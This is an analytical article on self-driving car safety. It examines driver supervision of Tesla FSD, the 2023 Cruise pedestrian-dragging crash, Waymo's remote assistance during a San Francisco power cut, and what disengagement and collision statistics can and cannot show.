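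A more recent crash shows how hard it can be to assign a cause. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends reported that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

These investigations show that drivers sometimes fail to supervise the car, but they cannot give a crash rate. NHTSA's counts include neither the miles driven nor the errors that drivers caught. The counts may also be incomplete, since NHTSA is concerned that Tesla under-reports related crashes, according to Electrek.

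### An expert's own crash

Raffi Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained people to intervene when a car made a mistake. *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026) describes his own experience as the supervisor. He had used FSD in his Tesla Model X for three years, at first only on highways. Then he tried it on a local road, and it worked well enough to become a habit.

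He was driving his children through a residential area near San Francisco when the car began a turn. The steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a concrete wall. He had a concussion, his children were unhurt and the car was beyond repair.

Krikorian had his hands on the wheel and knew the research on complacency, but he writes that he was "monitoring instead of steering". He blames systems that "make supervision feel pointless". He says he reacted at once but had no time to work out what was going wrong.

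His memory is hazy, he does not know what the software was doing, and he does not claim that it caused the crash. His own steering may have contributed. Still, his account is a reason not to assume that better-informed drivers would solve the problem. His insurance report also names him as the driver, so crash records like it could hide an error by the software.

### One takeover in 15,000 miles

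In *Techno-hype part 1*, David Rosenthal estimated how little practice people would get if their cars rarely needed them to drive. Waymo had reported that its test cars averaged about 5,000 miles between human interventions on California roads in 2016. Rosenthal supposed that ordinary people had cars three times as good, so each person would have to take over once every 15,000 miles, which is less than once a year and about 50 times in a lifetime. At a typical takeover, the person would have driven only about 25 times before, most recently more than a year earlier, and would face a situation too complex for the software.

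Test drivers bring years of ordinary driving to each takeover, so they cannot show how an owner without that experience would respond. Rosenthal compared this imaginary owner with the crew of Air France flight 447. Their autopilot disconnected during cruise when the airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the pilots reacted wrongly, stalled the aircraft and crashed. They were highly trained, but according to Rosenthal they had never experienced such a handover during cruise.

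He concluded that the handover problem gets worse as automation gets better, because the person has less experience. This conclusion depends on his assumption that people stop driving altogether. An owner who drives to work by hand and uses the system only on holidays would keep much of their driving skill, though perhaps not the habit of watching the system.

The pilots also knew that the autopilot had disconnected. In the comments on his piece *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), Rosenthal separates handovers that the computer starts from those in which the person decides that something is wrong, and he puts Krikorian's crash in the second group. In that kind of handover, the driver needs both the attention to notice the problem and the skill to recover.

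### When do rarer errors make the car more dangerous?

Rosenthal may be right about each takeover and still be wrong about the total danger, because a better car also needs fewer takeovers. Let *e* be the number of dangerous errors per mile, *m* the share that the driver misses or corrects too late, and *c* the chance that such an error injures someone. The rate of injury crashes from these errors is

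*e* × *m* × *c*.

If a car's errors become ten times rarer but drivers miss three times as large a share of them, the number of missed errors falls by 70%. If drivers miss 30 times as large a share, the number triples. The next table uses invented numbers to compare a slow and a fast loss of attention.

| Miles between errors | Share missed, slow loss | Missed errors per million miles | Share missed, fast loss | Missed errors per million miles |
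|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 30% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 100% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 3 | 100% | 10 |

With the slow loss, every improvement in the software makes the car safer, but with the fast loss, the first improvement makes it three times as dangerous. The driver may still think the car has become safer, because he has to intervene less often. The danger can grow only until the driver misses every error. After that, the car is effectively unsupervised, and each further improvement in the software reduces crashes in proportion.

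Suppose one missed error in ten injures someone. The car that makes an error every 10,000 miles would then have one injury crash per million miles from missed errors with the slow loss, and ten with the fast loss. Waymo's human benchmark for Phoenix is 1.98 injury crashes per million miles. In Rosenthal's case of one error per 15,000 miles, the driver would have to catch about 70% of the errors to keep these crashes alone down to the benchmark.

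The IIHS studies do not show which column is closer to the truth, because they did not vary how often the car made errors, but they do allow a rough calculation. If the last Volvo group missed every error while distracted and caught all the others, *m* would be about 30%. It could then only slightly more than triple, so making errors four times rarer would reduce the total however inattentive these drivers became. If they caught most errors despite the distractions, *m* would be lower and could grow by a larger factor.

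The other two factors may also change. Engineers tend to fix the most common and simplest errors first, so those that remain may be harder to correct, which raises *c*. A good record also encourages people to use the system in harder places, as Krikorian did when he moved from highways to local roads, and this can raise *e* again. So a car can become more dangerous even as interventions per mile fall, and only crashes or deliberately staged errors can show whether the total has risen or fallen.

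### Monitoring drivers and braking without them

Defenders of supervised systems reply that engineers can lower *m* by making drivers pay attention. The Tesla study supports part of this claim, since drivers usually responded to a reminder within about three seconds. But a sensor in the steering wheel cannot detect whether the driver is watching the road.

Tesla has used a camera that checks the driver's eyes as its main monitor since 2024, but its manual states that this monitoring does not work in poor light or when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes, according to Digital Trends. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many of the cars it covered did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take control. Better cameras can fix some of these problems, but a driver can look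 at the road without paying attention to it.

Another approach is to let the driver share the steering. Some systems stay on when the driver makes a small correction, while others switch off and have to be reactivated. In a survey of 1,260 owners, those with shared steering were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when something on the road looked worrying, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. These answers are only stated intentions, and the groups may differ because different kinds of people buy different cars.

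Automatic emergency braking reduces *c* instead. It works beneath the automation and brakes when a collision is close, even if the driver has noticed nothing. This is close to the automatic response that Bainbridge wanted for fast failures. IIHS (2024) found that Nissan Rogues with forward-collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. But that figure comes from ordinary driving, and silent failures may involve the very objects that cameras and radar detect poorly. Emergency braking also does little for a car that runs a red light or steers into a wall during a turn. It has to be switched on, too, and it was off in Uber's car in Tempe.

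### Have supervised systems raised crash rates?

If drivers' supervision failed badly and often, cars with partial automation might crash more than similar cars without it. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, looked for a difference in insurance claims and police reports for BMWs from 2013 to 2017 and Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. They found no clear increase in crashes with partial automation, and no clear safety benefit beyond that of features such as emergency braking.

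The Nissan results looked better than that, but the ProPILOT Assist system may not be the reason. Rogues with the system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without crash-avoidance features, and 44% fewer crashes in which the car left its lane. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system, and was greatest in the dark. Cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which may explain part of the difference.

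This is reasonable evidence against a large increase in crashes per car, but weak evidence about the crash rate while the systems were driving. The researchers could not tell whether the automation was on when a car crashed, and most owners use it only occasionally. If it is on for 10% of a car's miles and doubles the crash rate during them, the car's overall rate rises by only 10%. Differences in headlights could easily hide an increase that small, since acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with poor ones.

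The cars were also between five and eleven years old, with systems meant mainly for highways. Their record is weak evidence of how well drivers supervise FSD, which also drives through city junctions and makes fewer of the small errors that once kept drivers alert. The largest body of data on FSD is Tesla's own mileage statistics.

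## Is a stopped car a safe car?

A level 4 robotaxi does not rely on a driver, who might be asleep, distracted or slow to take the wheel. If it cannot continue, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stopped state that should carry the least risk available. The danger of this fallback, *f* in the model of risk per mile, comes from reaching the stopping place, standing there and moving off again.

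### Where the car stands and for how long

The faster the traffic, the harder it is for drivers to avoid a car that has stopped in their lane. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 25 miles per hour, the driver needs about 29 metres to stop. At 65 miles per hour, the driver needs about 128 metres. A collision at a full 65 miles per hour also has nearly seven times the energy of one at 25.

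Kröger and Brettin therefore consider a stop on a motorway more dangerous than one on a city street, where drivers are also more used to stationary vehicles. The hard shoulder is usually the least dangerous place to stop on a motorway, but the car may later have to rejoin fast traffic. A car stopped in a city lane may put its occupants in very little danger but still block an ambulance.

Time matters too, because new drivers approach the stopped car every minute. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal by Gyllenhammar and colleagues from 2021, under which a minimal risk condition is acceptable only in view of how often cars resort to it, how risky the position is and at what rate the stops are resolved. A simple formula shows why all three matter:

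injury crashes per mile while stopped = *n* × *h* × *T*

Here *n* is the number of stops per mile, *h* is the chance of an injury crash per minute of standing still, and *T* is the average number of minutes until the car leaves or somebody removes it. The product *hT* is the part of *f* from the time the car stands still. In the earlier example, the imaginary car matched the human benchmark when one fallback in 1,440 led to an injury crash. The next table uses invented values of *h* to show how long a car could stand in each place before it reached that limit.

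| Place | Chance of an injury crash per minute | Time until the risk reaches 1 in 1,440 |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb of a city street | 1 in 1,000,000 | 11.6 hours |
| Motorway hard shoulder | 1 in 200,000 | 2.3 hours |
| City traffic lane | 1 in 100,000 | 69 minutes |
| Motorway traffic lane | 1 in 1,000 | 42 seconds |

The imaginary car falls back about every 500 miles. If each fallback left it stopped in a city lane for two minutes, the time spent stopped would add 0.04 injury crashes per million miles. If the car had to wait 40 minutes for help each time, the increase would be 0.8. Faster help can therefore make the service safer even if the driving software stays the same.

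These values are invented because Kröger and Brettin rank the stopping places only for illustration and give no measured crash rates. To measure *h*, a company would have to publish how many minutes its cars spent stopped in each kind of place and how often another vehicle hit them.

The braking itself also adds to *f*. Some of the researchers behind Brettin and colleagues' teleoperation proposal had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions.

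### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where the woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal.

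| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, and the car is still accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
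| 1.78 | The car comes to a standstill with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over and begins to drag her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

According to Exponent, the car would have avoided hitting the woman if it had started braking when she entered its lane. Koopman points out that the car's software had tracked her and its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her, but the car did not treat either as a sign of danger.

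The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software chose what to do after a crash partly according to the point of impact, and it had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. According to recall documents published by NHTSA, the car would pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision and stay where it was after others. Because of the wrong classification, it drove towards the roadside and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

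The car's design allowed it to go as far as 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's body, which the software registered as a problem with the car's motion. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them after the collision but did not classify or track them.

Firefighters freed her with heavy rescue tools at about 9:40 p.m., 11 minutes after the crash, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan, the first impact with the Cruise car and the dragging may all have contributed to them, but the dragging resulted directly from a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

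Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a fault monitor would have detected nothing. The car failed because it misinterpreted its situation, and it chose its fallback based on the same misinterpretation. This makes Templeton's argument about short distances hard to apply to a novel situation. At his rate for a degraded car, one incident every 10,000 miles, a 20-foot journey would have a risk of about one in 2.6 million, but that figure is irrelevant when somebody is under the car.

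The crash also complicates the proposal that a car should normally have to leave the lanes of moving traffic before its stop counts as a minimal risk condition. That rule is sensible for a car with a failed sensor, but this car should have stayed stopped in its lane. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) includes the case in a table of incidents caused by stopping, although the car did harm by moving again after it had stopped.

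A simple change in procedure could have prevented the dragging. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for remote staff to confirm that it may move. Cruise paused its driverless fleet later that October and then recalled 950 driving systems to change how they behaved after a collision.

### How remote help works

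SAE's standard J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote driving, a person operates the steering, brakes or accelerator in real time through a radio link. In remote assistance, a person answers the car's request for information or advice, and the car continues to drive itself. An assistant might confirm that a traffic light is dark or mark a path around an obstacle.

Waymo uses the second arrangement. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants answer requests from the software, which can accept or reject their advice. They do not continuously watch the cars. In February 2026 the company had about 70 of them on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents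 could move a stopped car.

Other companies set different limits. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla told the office its operators could drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how heavily a company depends on its remote assistants or how many it needs.

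The report from Markey's office discusses latency at length, meaning the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds one way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Nuro gave an average of 200, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

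A car going 40 miles per hour travels about 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, so a delay that long would matter to somebody steering it. It makes little difference if the car is standing still and waiting for advice. The assistant is likely to take much longer than that to understand the scene, or to become free.

The advice can also be wrong. The companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous suggestions, but a Waymo car in Austin sent a query about whether a school bus had active signals, accepted the wrong answer and drove past the bus. The car sent the query because its software had low confidence, so the software was poorly placed to check the reply. About half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office sees this as a risk but doesn't show that it contributed to the mistake in Austin.

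A lost connection can leave the car without a prepared fallback. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and asks a remote operator to guide it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades. The operator can no longer guide the car, and its own software may be unable to stop it properly because the designers never intended it to drive there alone. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. To prevent this, they propose limiting where cars may rely on remote help.

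### Getting a stranded car moving again

Most rules and research on minimal risk manoeuvres cover only what happens until the car stops. Kröger and Brettin examine what happens next, focusing on privately owned cars. EU rules allow a fully automated car to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the reason for stopping is gone. The rules let the manufacturer decide the procedure. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO 23793-1, always requires a person to be involved before the car resumes its trip.

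That person has to find out why the car stopped, look at the road and the passengers, and check whether the problem has gone. The main options are then to leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic, or have it "limp" to a better place with reduced performance. If the car has stopped in a motorway lane, Kröger and Brettin recommend urgently trying to move it back into traffic or to the shoulder. But this could make things worse if the connection fails halfway, the car is damaged and swerves into the next lane, or the move surprises drivers who expected the car to stay still.

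The operator must judge all this mostly through the cameras and other sensors of the car that got into trouble. After the Cruise crash, for example, the software did not recognise the person under the car, and an operator who relied on its classification would have made the same mistake. The raw video would have been more useful. Operators may also have to switch suddenly from having little to do to handling an emergency, perhaps while looking after several cars, so their job has some of the problems Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

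Kröger and Brettin analysed five of their nearly 30 reasons for stopping in brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. For each, they drew a tree of yes-or-no questions about what might happen next. In most cases, the car could begin its manoeuvre safely and reach a stop, but in some it would have kept driving when it should not have. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. These exercises show what can go wrong but give no probabilities.

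Sometimes both staying stopped and moving carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin propose avoiding that choice by keeping the car off any road where a stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it could normally drive there without trouble. A company that followed this rule strictly might have to avoid long tunnels and bridges without shoulders. The car would be safer because it drove in fewer places, but the restriction would affect every trip that needed those roads, not only the few on which the car would have had to stop.

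### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes also ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new.

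Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent at least some time driving in the affected area. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above the usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

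The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that some of these had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that establishing whether a car had needed help would take an expert review. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest, some of which had parked out of the way.

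Most encounters with dark traffic lights went well. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and at least 5,400 of those crossings involved no two-minute stop. On an ordinary day, a single car that reached a dark light would probably have received a prompt answer.

A rough calculation shows why the same procedure can fail for a whole fleet. Suppose 70 assistants serve 3,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour at a random moment, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 assistants are busy. If the requests are independent, the chance that more than 70 cars need help at once is less than one in a trillion, so the company appears to have far more staff than it needs.

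Now suppose that a power cut makes 829 cars request help at once. Seventy assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, so nearly 550 cars wait more than two minutes, and the last waits almost six. The real requests did not all arrive together, and the staffing figure dates from two months later. Even so, the requests were not independent, because one power cut caused hundreds of them.

The delays can also reinforce each other. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Such an outage can therefore leave more cars needing remote help while cutting them off from it.

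Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the disruption an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. An earlier suspension would probably have helped, though it would not have cleared the streets at once. Incident reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

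### Blocked ambulances, fire engines and buses

The city's account of the power cut is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments. It counted 42 separate incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three of them directly affected the fire department:

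- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- During a building fire, a Waymo car blocked a street that an additional unit needed. The first unit had already reached the fire within four minutes.

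The substation incident happened more than two and a half hours before the backlog that Waymo described, so slow answers to confirmation requests do not explain everything that went wrong. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also slow. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. Meanwhile, the city's emergency number was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day. Six months earlier, dispatchers had needed five calls to the same hotline during another emergency, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

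Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move its cars. The city documented at least four, and thinks its count is too low because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The city also recorded seven incidents in which immobilised Waymo cars blocked buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes.

Similar problems have occurred without a power cut. Tandon and colleagues identify incidents from court records, local government documents and news reports. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, several cars pulled over because of a storm in Austin but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. It obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until a responder moved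 the car.

Tandon and colleagues conclude that "stopping is not equivalent to safety". They want cars to recognise people with authority over traffic, follow their gestures and spoken instructions, and accept help in moving out of the way. The Austin shooting supports this, because the car had avoided a collision but was still in the wrong place.

Their list cannot show how common such incidents are. It mixes documented events with statements made at a hearing, and one entry concerns a delivery robot. It also gives no comparison with human drivers, who sometimes block ambulances too. The woman in San Francisco is the only person on the list who was clearly hurt by a car's own fallback. Another entry mentions accidents after sudden stops but gives no injury count.

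The effects of delay are harder to trace. SFMTA didn't report in its filing what happened to the patient who was waiting for the ambulance, and nobody can infer an injury from the delay alone, because a 40-minute delay could be fatal for someone in cardiac arrest and harmless for someone with a sprained ankle. A crash count would miss any harm from the delay because the stopped car never touched the patient.

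### Shorter stops and better places

Defenders of driverless cars can reply that the typical stop is much less dramatic. It happens on a city street, where traffic is slow, and the car soon drives on. Even during the power cut, someone retrieved the car after fewer than 4% of the recorded stops. A human driver unsure what to do at a dark junction may also hesitate and hold up traffic.

Companies can also plan where a car will stop before it needs to. The German UNICAR*agil* design already gives the car an emergency path to a standstill while it is driving normally, and a planner could choose a path that ends beside the road, away from fire stations, tramlines and ramps. The storm in Austin shows that the planner must consider more than whether a space is empty, because some cars that had reacted sensibly to the weather still stopped where they obstructed traffic.

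Waymo changed its procedures after the power cut. A sudden rise in requests about dark lights now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also tell the cars that an area has a blackout, which reduces the number of confirmation requests. This should shorten stops and prevent many of them altogether. It also removes a human check from some crossings, so it makes the fleet safer only if the cars can cross dark junctions safely without that check. Waymo's record of more than 7,000 crossings is encouraging, but an assistant may have confirmed many of them.

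At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed with the city that companies rely too much on emergency workers to remove disabled cars, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the city's supervisors were not convinced the promised changes were enough. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. A blackout alert may do little in an earthquake that damages roads and takes down the mobile network.

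### How much harm does each stop do?

The power cut allows a rough estimate of how often a stop leads to an injury crash. Neither Waymo's filing nor the city's mentions an injury crash among the 1,593 long stops. If there were none, and the stops are a fair sample, *f* for stops of this kind is below about one in 530 with 95% confidence. The imaginary car would need an *f* of one in 1,440 to match the human benchmark, so this bound is too high to show that it would.

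The true figure may be far below one in 530, since many of the stops were probably harmless pauses in slow traffic. But the regulator asked about stoppages and emergency services, not specifically about injuries, so the filings might omit a crash. The sample also provides almost no evidence about motorways. A company that combined thousands of two-minute stops in city streets with a few in motorway lanes could report a reassuring average even if the motorway stops were very dangerous.

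California already collects stoppage reports from the companies, and these could answer much of this question. Waymo normally claims confidentiality for its data, though it voluntarily disclosed the totals for the power cut. The city has asked for the number, duration and location of the stops. Combined with crash reports, those details would give separate values of *h* and *T* for kerbs, city lanes and motorways.

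Even a good estimate of *f* would cover only injury crashes. During the power cut, the city recorded three obstructions of the fire department, or about one for every 530 long stops. This ratio comes from an exceptional day and does not apply to ordinary driving. But a fleet that stopped just as often on the day of an earthquake would block more streets while more people were waiting for ambulances, and the resulting delays would not raise its crash rate.

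## What do disengagement and supervised-mileage figures show?

Companies often summarize a self-driving car's reliability as miles per disengagement, collision or death. If a person sits at the wheel, this figure measures the car and the person together. A test car might finish 100,000 miles without a crash because its software made no dangerous errors, or because it made 50 and the driver caught them all. The crash figure is the same either way, but removing the driver would be far more dangerous in the second case.

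The number also depends on what the company counts as an event, who decides doubtful cases and which roads the car used. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, federal crash data include an incident in which a Tesla robotaxi dropped off a kerb at up to 3 mph. Tesla probably would not count such a gentle bump as a collision in its own statistics.

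### Google's 341 disengagements

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during testing, started by either the system or the test driver. California used to require companies to report every disengagement, but a single total can hide who started the switches and why. Consumer Watchdog's *Why Self-Driving Cars Fail* breaks down the 341 disengagements in Google's first report, which covers the period up to November 2015. In 272 cases the technology failed and handed control to the driver, and in the other 69 the driver felt compelled to intervene. The causes included bad weather, hardware failures, construction zones and software that mistook overhanging branches for an obstacle.

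Google's cars drove about 424,000 miles in that time. The company replayed the drivers' interventions in simulation and concluded that 13 of the 69 had prevented the car from touching another object.

| What counts as an event | Events | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Any disengagement | 341 | 1,240 |
| The system hands over | 272 | 1,560 |
| The driver steps in | 69 | 6,150 |
| The driver steps in and prevents a contact | 13 | 32,600 |

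The last row comes closest to a count of prevented crashes, though Google ran the simulation itself and had to assume how everyone on the road would have behaved.

The total of 341 combines safe failures with undetected ones. A system that hands over control has detected a problem, and with an alert test driver the failure may well be safe. A driver who takes over unasked may be correcting an error the system didn't detect. Suppose one car hands over 340 times and its driver takes over unasked once, while a second car hands over once and its driver takes over unasked 340 times. Both have 341 disengagements, but the second car would be much more dangerous without a driver because it rarely detected its errors.

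Google's figures do not give a usable value for *d*, the share of novel situations that a car detects. Dividing 272 by 341 gives 80%, but some handovers may have been false alarms, and some drivers may have stepped in needlessly. Errors that neither the car nor the driver noticed, and that had no consequences, left no record.

Miles per disengagement can fall when a car becomes safer, because a more sensitive novelty detector makes the car hand over control more often. A company can raise the figure by making the detector less sensitive, choosing easier roads or telling test drivers to wait longer before they intervene.

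### What California requires now

California's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*). The old reports covered every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and the department's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report a takeover only if the test driver is responding to a system failure, which the department defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

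The California DMV also collects data on hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The immobilisation reports cover only driverless cars and could help outsiders estimate how often such cars get stuck.

Under the narrower definition, a company no longer looks worse for having careful test drivers. But the definition may also leave out the errors that matter most in novel situations. For example, the software might misread a road worker's gesture while every component works as designed. A test driver who takes over at that moment has corrected a silent failure, but whether it appears in the report may depend on whether the company counts the misreading as a malfunction.

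### Tesla's miles per collision

Tesla publishes collision figures for FSD, the more capable of its two supervised systems. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* summarises the October 2026 edition, which covers 12 months in North America. Cars with FSD engaged drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions.

| Who or what was driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
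|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD and a supervising driver | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without those features | 845,915 | 285,435 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 | 225,322 |

Tesla classes a collision as major if an airbag or another restraint deploys. It also counts impacts that change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any moment in the five seconds before it, and it counts collisions regardless of fault.

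Tesla advertises that its cars have nine times fewer major collisions than the US average when using supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD). Compared with Teslas that people drive manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, they have three times fewer. Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the cars. The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, and Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that essentially any new car would have a lower collision rate than the US average.

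The national average is also unreliable. Tesla divides all the miles driven in the country by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Koopman points out that a car may need towing even if no airbag deployed, so the average includes crashes that Tesla leaves out of its own count. Unreported crashes bias the comparison the other way, since NHTSA estimates that police never learn of 32% of injury crashes. Tesla has no national count of minor collisions, so it takes the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars and applies it to the whole country.

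### How much do easier roads explain?

A common objection is that people use FSD mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier prepared for European regulators, reports that motorways made up 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025, compared with 46% of miles driven by hand with active safety features.

In the 2025 baseline that Koopman quotes, major collisions were about three times as frequent per mile off the motorway. If a motorway mile carries one unit of risk and any other mile carries three, the average risk per mile is

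0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 3 = 1.74 for the FSD miles, and

0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.08 for the manual miles.

The easier roads alone would therefore make the same driver look about 16% safer, which is far too little to explain a threefold difference. Tesla's figures for each type of road also suggest that easier roads don't fully explain the difference. With FSD, major collisions happened 69% less often on arterial roads, 50% less often on urban collector roads and 40% less often on local streets. But the FSD group includes only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group also includes older cars.

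Sorting by road does not make the driving conditions equal. Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and calls its results "observational associations". Drivers choose when to switch FSD on. The system may also turn itself off when driving gets hard, and Koopman mentions reports that it does so in sun glare. The driver then drives the difficult stretch, and Tesla counts a crash more than five seconds after the handover as manual. NHTSA's reporting rules use a 30-second window. Handing over in difficult conditions can therefore lower FSD's crash rate and raise the manual rate Tesla compares it with.

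The manual baseline has worsened slightly. In February 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, Teslas with active safety features had one major collision per 2.2 million miles of manual driving, compared with 2.0 million in October. This could happen if drivers used FSD for more of their easy miles, though other changes could also explain it.

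FSD's advantage is smaller in Australia and New Zealand, where drivers using it had 40% fewer collisions per kilometre than those driving Teslas by hand, according to techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km*. In the North American table, the reduction is about 60% when major and minor collisions are combined. The Australasian result is based on about 90 collisions with FSD, enough that chance is unlikely to explain the whole 40%.

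Koopman concludes that Tesla's figures show nothing useful about practical safety, and that a fair comparison might find FSD either safer or more dangerous than manual driving. That conclusion seems slightly too strong. The manual miles would have to be much riskier than the FSD miles on the same types of road to fully explain a threefold gap. That is possible, but the figures are still some evidence that supervised FSD does not greatly increase collisions.

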